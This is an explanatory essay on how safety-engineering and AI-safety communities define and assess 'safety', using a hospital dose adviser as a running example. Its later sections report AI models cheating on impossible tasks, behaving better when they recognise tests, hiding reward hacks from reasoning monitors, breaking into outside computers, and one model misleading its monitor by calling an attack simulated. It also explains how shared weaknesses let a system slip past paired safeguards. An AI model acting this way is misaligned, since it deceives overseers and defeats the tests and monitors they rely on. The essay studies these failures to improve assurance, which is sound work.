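One question that remains after this second round is whether funders and officials should favour research that uses established methods for finding and reducing hazards. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that they should not. They compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent. The second gives automatic priority to catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third gives it to engineering methods. They conclude that the first would probably prevent the most harm, because the others would sometimes pass over a project expected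 to prevent more.

The best objection is that this comparison assumes people can tell in advance which projects are better. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, of which 20 would reduce harm. Sixty use established engineering methods, and 18 of those would reduce harm. Only two of the other 40 would. A funder who can't tell which proposals are useful and picks ten at random from all 100 will get two useful ones on average. Picking ten at random from the 60 engineering proposals gives an average of three. A funder with perfect judgement could pick ten useful proposals from all 100, and would gain nothing by ruling out the two that don't use engineering methods.

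Favouring engineering methods therefore makes sense only if reviewers judge poorly and the methods are a good sign of useful work. Both are questions of fact, and the answers may differ between medical pumps, which engineers have studied for decades, and systems that nobody has built yet. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case is strongest for the future systems because, as they point out, traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of harm from autonomous AI agents.

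A disagreement about values may also remain. Some people worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that the field would still prioritize work on catastrophes wherever that work was a better way to reduce harm, though they suspect it isn't. Someone who thinks preventing human extinction matters more than preventing any number of smaller harms could accept all their definitions and still reject that way of setting priorities.

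### When a word is worth arguing about

Chalmers accepts that some verbal disputes matter. A dispute over whether a killing counts as "murder" may partly be about how to use the word, but the answer can change people's lives. The same is true of "safety" once it appears in a law, a contract or a call for research proposals.

How people define "safety" can determine who counts as an expert. If officials ask for a safety expert to review the dose adviser, and the word is read narrowly, they might get someone who tests whether models help to make weapons, and nobody who knows how pumps injure patients.

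The definition of "AI safety" can also affect who gets money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe two papers that report similar experiments on present-day models. Only one presents its results as relevant to future, more capable systems. If "AI safety" means preventing future catastrophes, only that paper belongs to the field, even though the experiments are equally informative. A funder who used this definition would reward researchers for how they describe their work.

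Finally, the word "safety" affects what a regulator receives. If a form asks for "safety testing", the language model's developer can send results showing that the model refused harmful requests, and the hospital may never learn about the pounds and kilograms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. A regulator can prevent the first problem by stating which hazards the tests must cover, but it must then decide what "safety" should mean on the form, and developers and hospitals may disagree about that.

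Many arguments of this kind are metalinguistic negotiations, in which people use a word in conflicting ways and thereby argue about how they ought to use it. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) applies this term to, among others, a radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. The speakers knew how fast Secretariat was and which races he had won. One used "athlete" for animals as well as people, the other only for people, and both were right by their own definitions.

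Plunkett and Sundell say the speakers still disagree, because each wants the word used differently. They may care about the word because they disagree about something else, such as whether a horse deserves that kind of honour. The stakes are higher when people argue about whether waterboarding is "torture". The United Nations defines torture by severe suffering, while a former US Justice Department definition required pain as intense as that of death, organ failure or lasting damage to the body. Stating both definitions explains why people give different answers, but it doesn't settle which definition a government should use.

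*Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023) distinguishes disputes about what a word already means from negotiations over how it should be used. A survey of researchers could settle a dispute about what "safety" already means by showing how each community uses the word, but it could not show how a new law ought to use it.

Suppose a speaker at a government hearing says that biased doses are "an ethics problem, not a safety problem". The speaker may agree with everyone in the room about which patients get worse doses and how badly it harms them, but is still proposing that people responsible for safety leave bias to somebody else. Plunkett and Sundell note that such proposals can differ in their audience and scope. Here, the speaker may be addressing the officials who control a budget more than the researchers who study bias, and may want the narrow meaning of "safety" to apply in one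 law or everywhere.

Khlaaf, like Harding and Kirk-Giannini, openly proposes a definition and gives reasons for it, which makes it easier to see what would follow from accepting it. Khlaaf's definition would make it harder for a developer to offer good intentions in place of a hazard analysis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences.

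People who agree on how to use a word may still disagree about values. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over a word's meaning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Even if all four communities adopted one definition of "safety", two safety engineers who had always shared that definition could still disagree about how much risk of an overdose a patient should run for better pain relief.

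## Can a model be safe by itself, or only a system in a defined use?

Safety engineers apply the word "safe" to a system in a stated use, while many developers of general-purpose models call a model safe or dangerous before anyone has decided what to do with it. McDermid and colleagues, who named these approaches "downstream" and "upstream" safety respectively, think that safety has to be judged in context but that engineers could learn from tests of models.

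### One robot in two buildings

Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can use on contact and take great care over its control software. In a factory the people at risk are likely to be maintenance staff. The most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it on again from a safe distance. A safety argument written for the factory would not cover the same robot in a care home, where a resident might stumble into it.

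| | Downstream safety | Upstream safety |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying science | Tracing how faults lead to failures, and checking whether the intended function is itself safe | Measuring what a model can do, and reshaping it in repeated rounds |
| Identifying risks | Finding hazards in a particular use, with their causes and effects | Judging how capable a model is, for instance at cyberattacks, and what that could do to society |
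| Controlling risks | Spare parts, parts of different design, and very dependable critical parts | Testing and improving the model, filtering its inputs, and monitoring its use |

McDermid and colleagues knew of nobody who had proposed an underlying science for upstream safety, so they suggested one themselves. The two methods produce different kinds of findings. An engineer can trace an overdose to a wrong rate, a wrong weight and a typing mistake, and can add a check at any of those points. A tester who finds that a model can obtain computing power and run extra copies of itself has found an ability, which may not lead to harm. McDermid and colleagues point out that the copies might be searching for signs of cancer or drawing cats.

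Engineers sometimes assess a part without knowing its use. Under the car standard ISO 26262, such a part is a "safety element out of context". One of the three researchers advised on one such part, a flat electric motor. A carmaker might fit one to every wheel, one to each front wheel plus one to the rear axle, or motors only at the rear. Analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing a specific car. The motor had only a few arrangements, but nobody can list all the uses of a language model.

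### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Dobbe mainly criticizes the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which defines an AI system's safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Dobbe objects that this describes a model's reliability, while harm depends on what people and other machines do with the output. For example, an accurate face-recognition system could help someone persecute a minority. The report's definition of a system covers the model, its interface and its filters but leaves out the users, which makes it easy to overlook remedies such as training staff or banning a use.

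Dobbe also objects to models being general-purpose. Steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such limit, so people keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should do. For safety-critical work, Dobbe would often prefer a simpler model built for the task.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of assuming that a part that was safe in one aircraft will be safe in another. According to Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was acceptable because it had worked well in a military tanker aircraft. The MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues think people make the same mistake when they treat a good benchmark score as proof that an AI product is safe.

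"Oxymoron" is still too strong. Dobbe's argument rules out a certificate that covers every use of a model, but a hospital could put a general-purpose model inside its dose adviser and argue that the adviser is safe on one ward. A safety standard adds assurance, but its absence doesn't make a product dangerous, either. In a discussion of the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, one commenter imagined a car with the same metal rod, whether or not a safety standard for rods existed. The car would be equally safe in both cases, but using the rod without the standard would be foolish.

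### The phishing e-mail

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the engineers' reasoning to misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). An attacker might use a model to write a phishing e-mail telling an employee that a deadline is close and asking them to open an attachment. The text is ordinary office prose, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. To avoid writing any such e-mail, the model would have to refuse to write e-mails at all. The best defences are therefore outside the model, such as software that scans incoming mail.

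Narayanan and Kapoor apply the claim mainly to misuse, and less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking. They also accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used. They originally also listed intimate images made without consent, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown consented.

Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) considers giving the model more context. To judge a user's intentions, the model might need extensive access to their private data, which would create a new target for thieves. The essay argues that the primary defence against misaligned AI lies outside the model too. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue for strengthening hospitals, power grids and the screening of synthetic biology orders rather than restricting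 models. They accept that restrictions may help in the short run, but estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones.

### What a model carries into every use

The case for judging a model by itself begins with how many uses it has. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says it is impossible to list every conceivable situation even for driving. A hazard analysis of everything people might do with a language model would never be finished, so a developer could not wait for one.

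A model also keeps its abilities in uses nobody listed. A model that can find unknown flaws in software can do so whether a hospital or a criminal is running it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few large technology companies. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* attributes that decision to the model's skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic called it both its most aligned model and its most dangerous, according to *Monday AI Radar 21*. Harmful tendencies can also carry over from one use to another. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in tests run by two separate organisations.

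METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that a model can cause harm before it is part of any product. Employees might secretly misuse a powerful model, or the model might pursue unintended goals while the developer is still training it. Thieves might also steal its weights, the numbers that training has set, and they can do so as long as the weights exist, even if the company withdraws the model from sale. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must secure long before there is any product. A later incident supports METR's argument. In January 2026, the month before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, an early version of the model broke into outside computers.

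Engineers can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that a developer's own offices are also a context of use, with staff, permissions and servers. METR's remedies include monitoring internal use and guarding the weights, both of which change that system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) calls for a description of this context. The reviewers could not tell which teams at Google DeepMind would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight.

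The reply doesn't work for stolen weights. A thief runs the model without the filters, the monitor or the nurse, so the developer's system no longer matters. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* argues that defenders should concentrate on the effects of misuse, because sophisticated users can already run capable open models without guardrails. That advice applies once the weights are out, when only other people can reduce the harm. Before then, the developer can still change what the model can do or decide not to build it.

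The hardest disagreement is about models more capable than the people guarding them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control can be sufficient without alignment. If a model can get past every safeguard around it, the only remaining protection is its alignment. This argument depends on a forecast about future models. Blocking internet access would have been enough to prevent the break-ins in Anthropic's tests.

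### Where the model ends

Some of the dispute comes from an unclear boundary between models and systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. It proposes that a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By this definition, a developer that tests a model behind a content filter and then reports a "safe model" has tested a system.

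Who is held responsible can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material, it held them responsible rather than the underlying model because it found that other parts of the app had led the model to produce the material. There is also no single final system to assess. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how a model and its safeguards can together become a component of a larger system, which then needs its own assurance. For example, the hospital's dose adviser contains the language-model developer's product and is itself part of the ward.

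### An operational design domain for a general model

Khlaaf wants general models to have operational design domains, as self-driving cars do. Other industries have adopted the idea. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reports that Europe's aviation regulator applies it to any AI-based system, and *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a German specification for railways.

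Khlaaf's version has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at risk. Assessors look for hazards that arise when these categories combine. One of Khlaaf's entries combines a health application, training data and race. The hazard is that a skin-cancer classifier may miss a cancer on darker skin because its training data under-represent some groups.

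A developer that offers a model for several applications must assess it separately for each. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

Defining a domain is practical for a hospital, which can limit the adviser to adults on one surgical ward, one strength of morphine and nurses who have had the training. It is harder for the language model's developer. Khlaaf lists 17 application areas, from law to defence, and 19 protected characteristics, which already make 323 pairs to examine. A domain that covers all 17 areas excludes almost nothing, but a developer that keeps only one no longer has a general-purpose product to sell.

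A narrow domain also helps only if somebody notices when the model leaves it. A car can detect rain, but a model can't tell a marketing e-mail from a phishing one. A second neural network could monitor the boundary, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* points out that this network would need a domain of its own. Khlaaf's proposal therefore works best for an organisation that deploys a model and can control who uses it. It gives little protection against someone who steals the model, because they have no reason to respect the domain.

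### What observation would decide?

Whether the word "safe" applies to models or systems is a choice of definition, so no observation can settle it. However, researchers could find out how well tests of a model predict harm in use by putting several models into the same set of systems and counting the dangerous errors.

Suppose model A causes 2 dangerous infusion rates per 10,000 doses on the adult ward and 9 on the children's ward, while model B causes 5 on the adult ward and 4 on the children's ward. Which model is safer would then depend on the ward. If B were instead worse on every ward, and in law firms and factories too, it would be useful to know that before choosing a use, even though the number of injuries would still depend on the use.

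The evidence so far is mixed on whether a model's behaviour in one setting predicts its behaviour in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good result on the blackmail test was a poor guide to how it behaved elsewhere. But Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in two organisations' tests suggest that some behaviour does carry over between settings. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored use. This supports METR's warning about harm inside the developer, but also the engineers' doubts about judging a model by tests done beforehand.

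Both positions can be true because showing that something is dangerous takes different evidence from showing that it is safe. A chemist can tell that nitroglycerine is dangerous without knowing who will buy it, but can't tell from a sample whether a warehouse storing it is safe. Likewise, a test may show that a model is too dangerous to release, but even after a good result, someone still has to examine the setting where it will be used, such as a hospital ward. Most people in this dispute accept something close to this. METR considers testing before release likely to be necessary but insufficient, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes technical solutions in general as necessary but insufficient. Researchers still disagree about where to spend most of the effort.

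### From model tests to hazards on the ward

McDermid and colleagues propose connecting the two kinds of work by using tests of a general-purpose model to help engineers look for hazards. Engineers already use HAZOP guide words such as "no" and "more" as prompts, and the tests could supply others, which the researchers call "deviation classes". One class, distributional shift, would prompt engineers working on a self-driving car that is moving from France to Germany to ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are large enough for the car to detect them at the same distance.

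The table applies the idea to the dose adviser.

| Finding from model tests | Question for the ward | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls with unfamiliar cases | Will anyone use the adviser for a child? | Software that rejects patients outside the stated range |
| The model agrees with users who are wrong | What rate does it propose if a nurse insists on the wrong weight? | A weight taken directly from the scales, with its unit |
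| The model finds shortcuts to reward | Could it reduce complaints of pain by sedating patients too deeply? | A breathing monitor that can stop the pump by itself |
| The model mistakes real events for simulations | Could it treat a live patient as part of a staff exercise? | A separate copy for training staff |

The developer could run the tests once and give the findings to every customer, and each customer would work out what the findings mean for its own use. Neither could do this alone, since the developer doesn't know the ward and the hospital can't test the model as thoroughly.

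McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative. Engineers can say what counts as a deviation in a pump because they know what the pump should do, but a general-purpose model has no such narrow purpose. The work would also be too much to do by hand, so McDermid and colleagues suggest using software to inject simulated deviations and record the effects. The hospital would need a new list whenever the developer changed the model.

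Some dangers don't fit on such a list. McDermid and colleagues compare the theft of a model's weights to an aircraft engine bursting and cutting power, fuel and hydraulic lines together. Engineers analyse such a burst separately because the damage spreads so far. McDermid and colleagues would give risks of this kind to national AI regulators and leave particular products to the regulators who already know them, such as a coastguard agency for software that plans ships' voyages.

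## How much evidence is enough, and can tests of a strategic system supply it?

A hospital that has checked its dose adviser for hazards still has to decide how many test doses the adviser must get right before nurses rely on it. Safety engineers can calculate this number if the tests are a fair sample of real use. Alignment researchers accept the arithmetic but doubt that tests can be a fair sample for a strategic system, one that adjusts its behaviour to how it expects people to respond.

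### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose the adviser proposes doses for *n* test patients and none is dangerous. If the true chance of a dangerous dose is *p* each time, and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, engineers rule out every value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

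(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For a machine that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate, the same rule applies with hours in place of tasks.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing it needs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks |
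| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 tasks |
| Fewer than 1 in a million | 3 million tasks |
| Fewer than 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The last row is a common target for catastrophic failures in airliners. It is less strict than it sounds because it applies to each critical system separately, and an aircraft has many. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, if one such system just met the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure from that system in 30 years.

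Testing more copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, considers a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for ten billion hours, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years to see a failure.

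Finding and fixing faults isn't enough either, because the faults that show up most often are fixed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Every repair can also introduce a new fault.

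These enormous figures apply to machines that testers have to run in real time. Testers can put cases through a dose adviser much faster than they would arise in use. If each proposal takes ten seconds, a thousand copies could work through three million invented patients in under nine hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Their doubts were now about the test software and whatever decides which answers are correct. For the adviser, somebody would need to know the right dose for all three million patients. If the marking program ignored kidney disease, the adviser could pass every test and still harm patients with weak kidneys.

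### What engineers use instead of testing alone

One solution is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidance for the British nuclear industry against ever assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. Supporting a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 tests without a failure, which is practical for a simple shutdown program.

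Civil aviation relied on how companies develop software. Its guidance described good practice instead of setting a numerical limit for software errors, on the grounds that no available method of estimating them was trustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this replaced evidence nobody could provide with evidence that was also insufficient. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, they would put its chance of succeeding in the next at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. That leaves about an 8% chance of failure, far higher than one in a billion.

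IEC 61508 has the same difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard recommends statistical testing most strongly at its strictest integrity level, even though it acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Engineers also keep designs simple, change them gradually and prove properties mathematically. A proof covers every input, which no test can, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. If the scales report pounds but the description specifies kilograms, the proof won't reveal the error.

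The aviation record suggests that the combination works even though nobody can prove it in advance. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check the system against its safety requirements. Like Leveson, they trace the accidents to faulty requirements. But they attribute much of engineers' confidence to understanding how a design works. Assessors of a trained model fall back on testing it from outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby say gives very low confidence.

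### Failure rates in frontier evaluations

Tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, find failure rates far higher than an aircraft engineer would accept. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rates at which two models cheated on impossible tasks.

| Test and model | Cheating without a warning against it | Cheating after a warning |
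|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Computer use, Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks.

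A rate of 20% is 200,000 times one in a million, but the two numbers measure different things. The 20% is the chance of cheating once a model meets a task designed to provoke it. The engineers' target is the chance of a dangerous failure in ordinary use, with all the safeguards in place. To get from one to the other, somebody has to know how often ordinary work resembles the trap and how often a safeguard catches the result. If 1 hospital task in 10,000 were impossible, the model cheated on 20% of those, and a nurse caught nine cheats in ten, then

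1/10,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 in 500,000

tasks would end in an undetected cheat, and only some of those would hurt anyone. All three inputs are invented. A developer can measure the middle one before release, but the others depend on the ward.

Even if a model behaves well in all of 300 independent tests, the rule supports only the claim that its failure rate is below 1% in tests of that kind. A model that did a million such tasks a day could fail almost 10,000 times a day and stay below that rate.

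### When the system can recognise a test

Littlewood and Strigini insisted in 1993 that tests must be statistically representative of use, because the same program can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another. Engineers therefore work hard to choose realistic test cases. Alignment researchers worry that realistic cases aren't enough if the system can detect that it is being tested.

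Car engineers have met a simple version of this problem. In 2015, US regulators announced that software in Volkswagen diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. More laboratory tests would have kept producing clean results. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, but a trained model might learn something similar without anyone intending it.

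Suppose the dose adviser recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in them, but treats the other 10% as real patients. Only the unrecognised tests say anything about real use, so the rule becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(0.1 × *n*)

Three million clean tests now support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 100,000. If the adviser recognises every test, they provide no evidence for any bound, however many are run. The testers can't tell from the results which situation they are in, because the results are clean in both.

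Current models behave differently when they notice a test. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 8% of the time once researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested. Repeating the original tests would not have uncovered this rate of misbehaviour.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the researcher peralice gave two of Anthropic's Claude models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. In some runs, one sentence added at the start of the instructions stated that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. This sentence cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

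The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used one environment, so peralice calls the findings tentative. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint that honesty mattered, in which case Fable 5.2 was following an implied instruction. The motive makes little difference to the bound, because a tester who measured 7% with that sentence in place would have a poor estimate of what the model does without it.

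The same post reports that, on a set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, and peralice's impression is that the two models lie and exploit weak graders about equally often. Some of Fable's better score may therefore come from recognising traps.

A model that recognizes a test might also hide an ability by failing on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers evaluation awareness together with deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

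### Penalising what a model writes

Developers can look for such behaviour in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. That helps only while the model writes down what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%.

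The shortcuts themselves continued. According to Google's full report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions during the run. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Anyone counting hacks by reading the reasoning would have seen a 10% drop, even though the total rose.

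In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and no released model came from it, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the result as a reason Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, but here too the model may have recognised the tests.

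Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark did not yet exist. A hospital that had bought a monitor to read that model's reasoning would have relied on a property nobody had measured.

### Two safeguards with a shared weakness

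Since neither tests nor written reasoning can carry the whole argument, developers add safeguards around the model. Suppose one program reads the dose adviser's reasoning and another checks the dose it proposes, and each misses 1 dangerous dose in 100. If they fail independently, both miss the same dose with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each program's misses come from one shared cause, such as a gap in the data that trained them both. The shared cause defeats both programs for 1 dangerous dose in 1,000. Each also misses 0.9% for reasons of its own, so the total is about

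0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081, or roughly 1 in 900

A small overlap has made the pair fail about eleven times as often. Adding a third program with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared cause still makes all three fail for 1 dose in 1,000. Cutting the overlap from a tenth to a hundredth helps far more, lowering the original pair's failure rate to about 1 dose in 5,000.

AI safeguards are likely to share some failures. Two programs built on the same language model may misjudge the same patient. A false statement by the adviser may also mislead both, as one misled Anthropic's monitor when Mythos 5 wrote that its attack was simulated. McDermid and colleagues suggest that engineers' analysis of such common failures could help assess how strong a model's guardrails are.

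Separate development teams reduce the overlap but don't remove it. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

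Testing also can't easily show that two good safeguards are independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. They actually fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, but testers could run the pair for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

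All these rates are averages over cases that arise by chance. If a system were looking for a way past its two safeguards, it might find the cases that both miss and produce them on purpose. The 1 in 900 figure would then be a poor estimate of how often the system succeeded.

### The engineers' reply

Safety engineers can answer that they already plan for intelligent opponents. Nuclear engineers design against stated threats from attackers as well as earthquakes and floods. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a British security agency's slogan that a system that isn't secure isn't safe. They criticise AI developers for trying to reduce risk mainly by adjusting the model, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They would instead surround the model with an independent guard simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

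Hazard analysis can also include deception. Pan and colleagues list dishonesty as one way an AI agent can fail, and recommend limiting the agent's authority as one would limit an untrusted account on a computer network. A safety case can also treat hidden aims as a hazard. An engineer working on the dose adviser could list "gives a false reason for a dangerous dose" beside "receives the weight in pounds". The resulting safety requirement might be that nothing the adviser writes can change the pump's maximum rate.

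A limiter of this kind makes the 3/*n* rule useful again, because it only compares one number with a maximum and can't detect a test. If the limiter blocks all of 30,000 excessive rates in realistic trials, the hospital can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000. This holds whatever the adviser's intentions, even if the adviser proposes an excessive rate every time, as long as the adviser can't alter the limiter or the maximum.

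The reply works less well when nobody can say in advance what a dangerous output looks like. A maximum rate doesn't stop a dose that is too low, or one that is normal for most patients but wrong for a particular patient. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards where checking a result is easier than producing it, but checking a long piece of research or a large program is often no easier than producing it.

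Their method also requires engineers to justify a worst case, such as the largest credible tsunami. Engineers can consult geological records for tsunamis. The malicious actors Bloomfield and Rushby discuss are people, and engineers have nothing like the geological record for a model that deceives its testers and may be more capable than they are. Engineers can still limit what such a model can reach, but they can't use its clean test record to estimate how often it would do harm if those limits failed.

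## Whose harms count, and who decides what risk is acceptable?

Even if a hospital knew exactly how often its dose adviser would go wrong, it would still have to decide which kinds of harm to count and how much risk of each to accept. Those decisions depend on what people value, so the hospital can't settle them by testing more.

### How far "safety" has spread

Safety engineers originally worked to prevent harm to people's health and property, and later to the environment. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has since undergone concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual broadening of the meanings of words about harm. "Bullying", for example, used to mean repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. The word came to cover behaviour in new settings, such as offices and the internet, and milder acts, including unintended ones.

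The meaning of "safety" has widened in the same two directions. It has spread sideways to systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or damage to democracy, and to human extinction. It has also spread downwards, from trauma and severe psychological injury to anxiety and emotional dependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology. Chatbots talk to the public, which a reactor's control system never did, and can upset or manipulate millions of people.

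"Creep" doesn't describe all of this history well. By David Krueger's account, people who feared extinction adopted the engineers' word for a worry they already had, rather than gradually stretching its meaning. Extinction is also not an entirely new kind of harm, since it would consist largely of deaths, which engineers have always counted. It differs mainly in its scale and in the lack of any earlier case to learn from.

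Fearnley and Habli find benefits and costs in the wider meaning of "safe", but don't say whether it is better overall. Analysts who look for more kinds of harm can see how those harms interact. Developers who can't assume that everyone means the same thing by "safe" have to state in a safety case which harms they considered and for whom they reduced them. That benefit depends on a reviewer insisting on this statement, because developers can also use a broad word to avoid being specific.

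Defining "safety" broadly causes quarrels between factions, overloads the discipline and makes the word vague. After the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retrain workers. A vague definition also lets a developer present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

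### Distress counts, injustice does not

*Risk of What?*, a January 2025 preprint by ten researchers at York, including Fearnley, Cairns and Habli, proposes that safety should cover physical and psychological harm, and that systemic harm should be left to the wider field of ethical AI. It defines psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes passing frustration. An annoying chatbot could still be safe if the risk of frustrating its users were acceptable.

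They leave out systemic harms for practical reasons. They say engineers can't identify the causes of these harms or estimate their likelihood with existing methods, because the harms build up over years through politics, culture and the economy. They also worry that trying to prevent every undesirable outcome would stretch safety engineering beyond its expertise.

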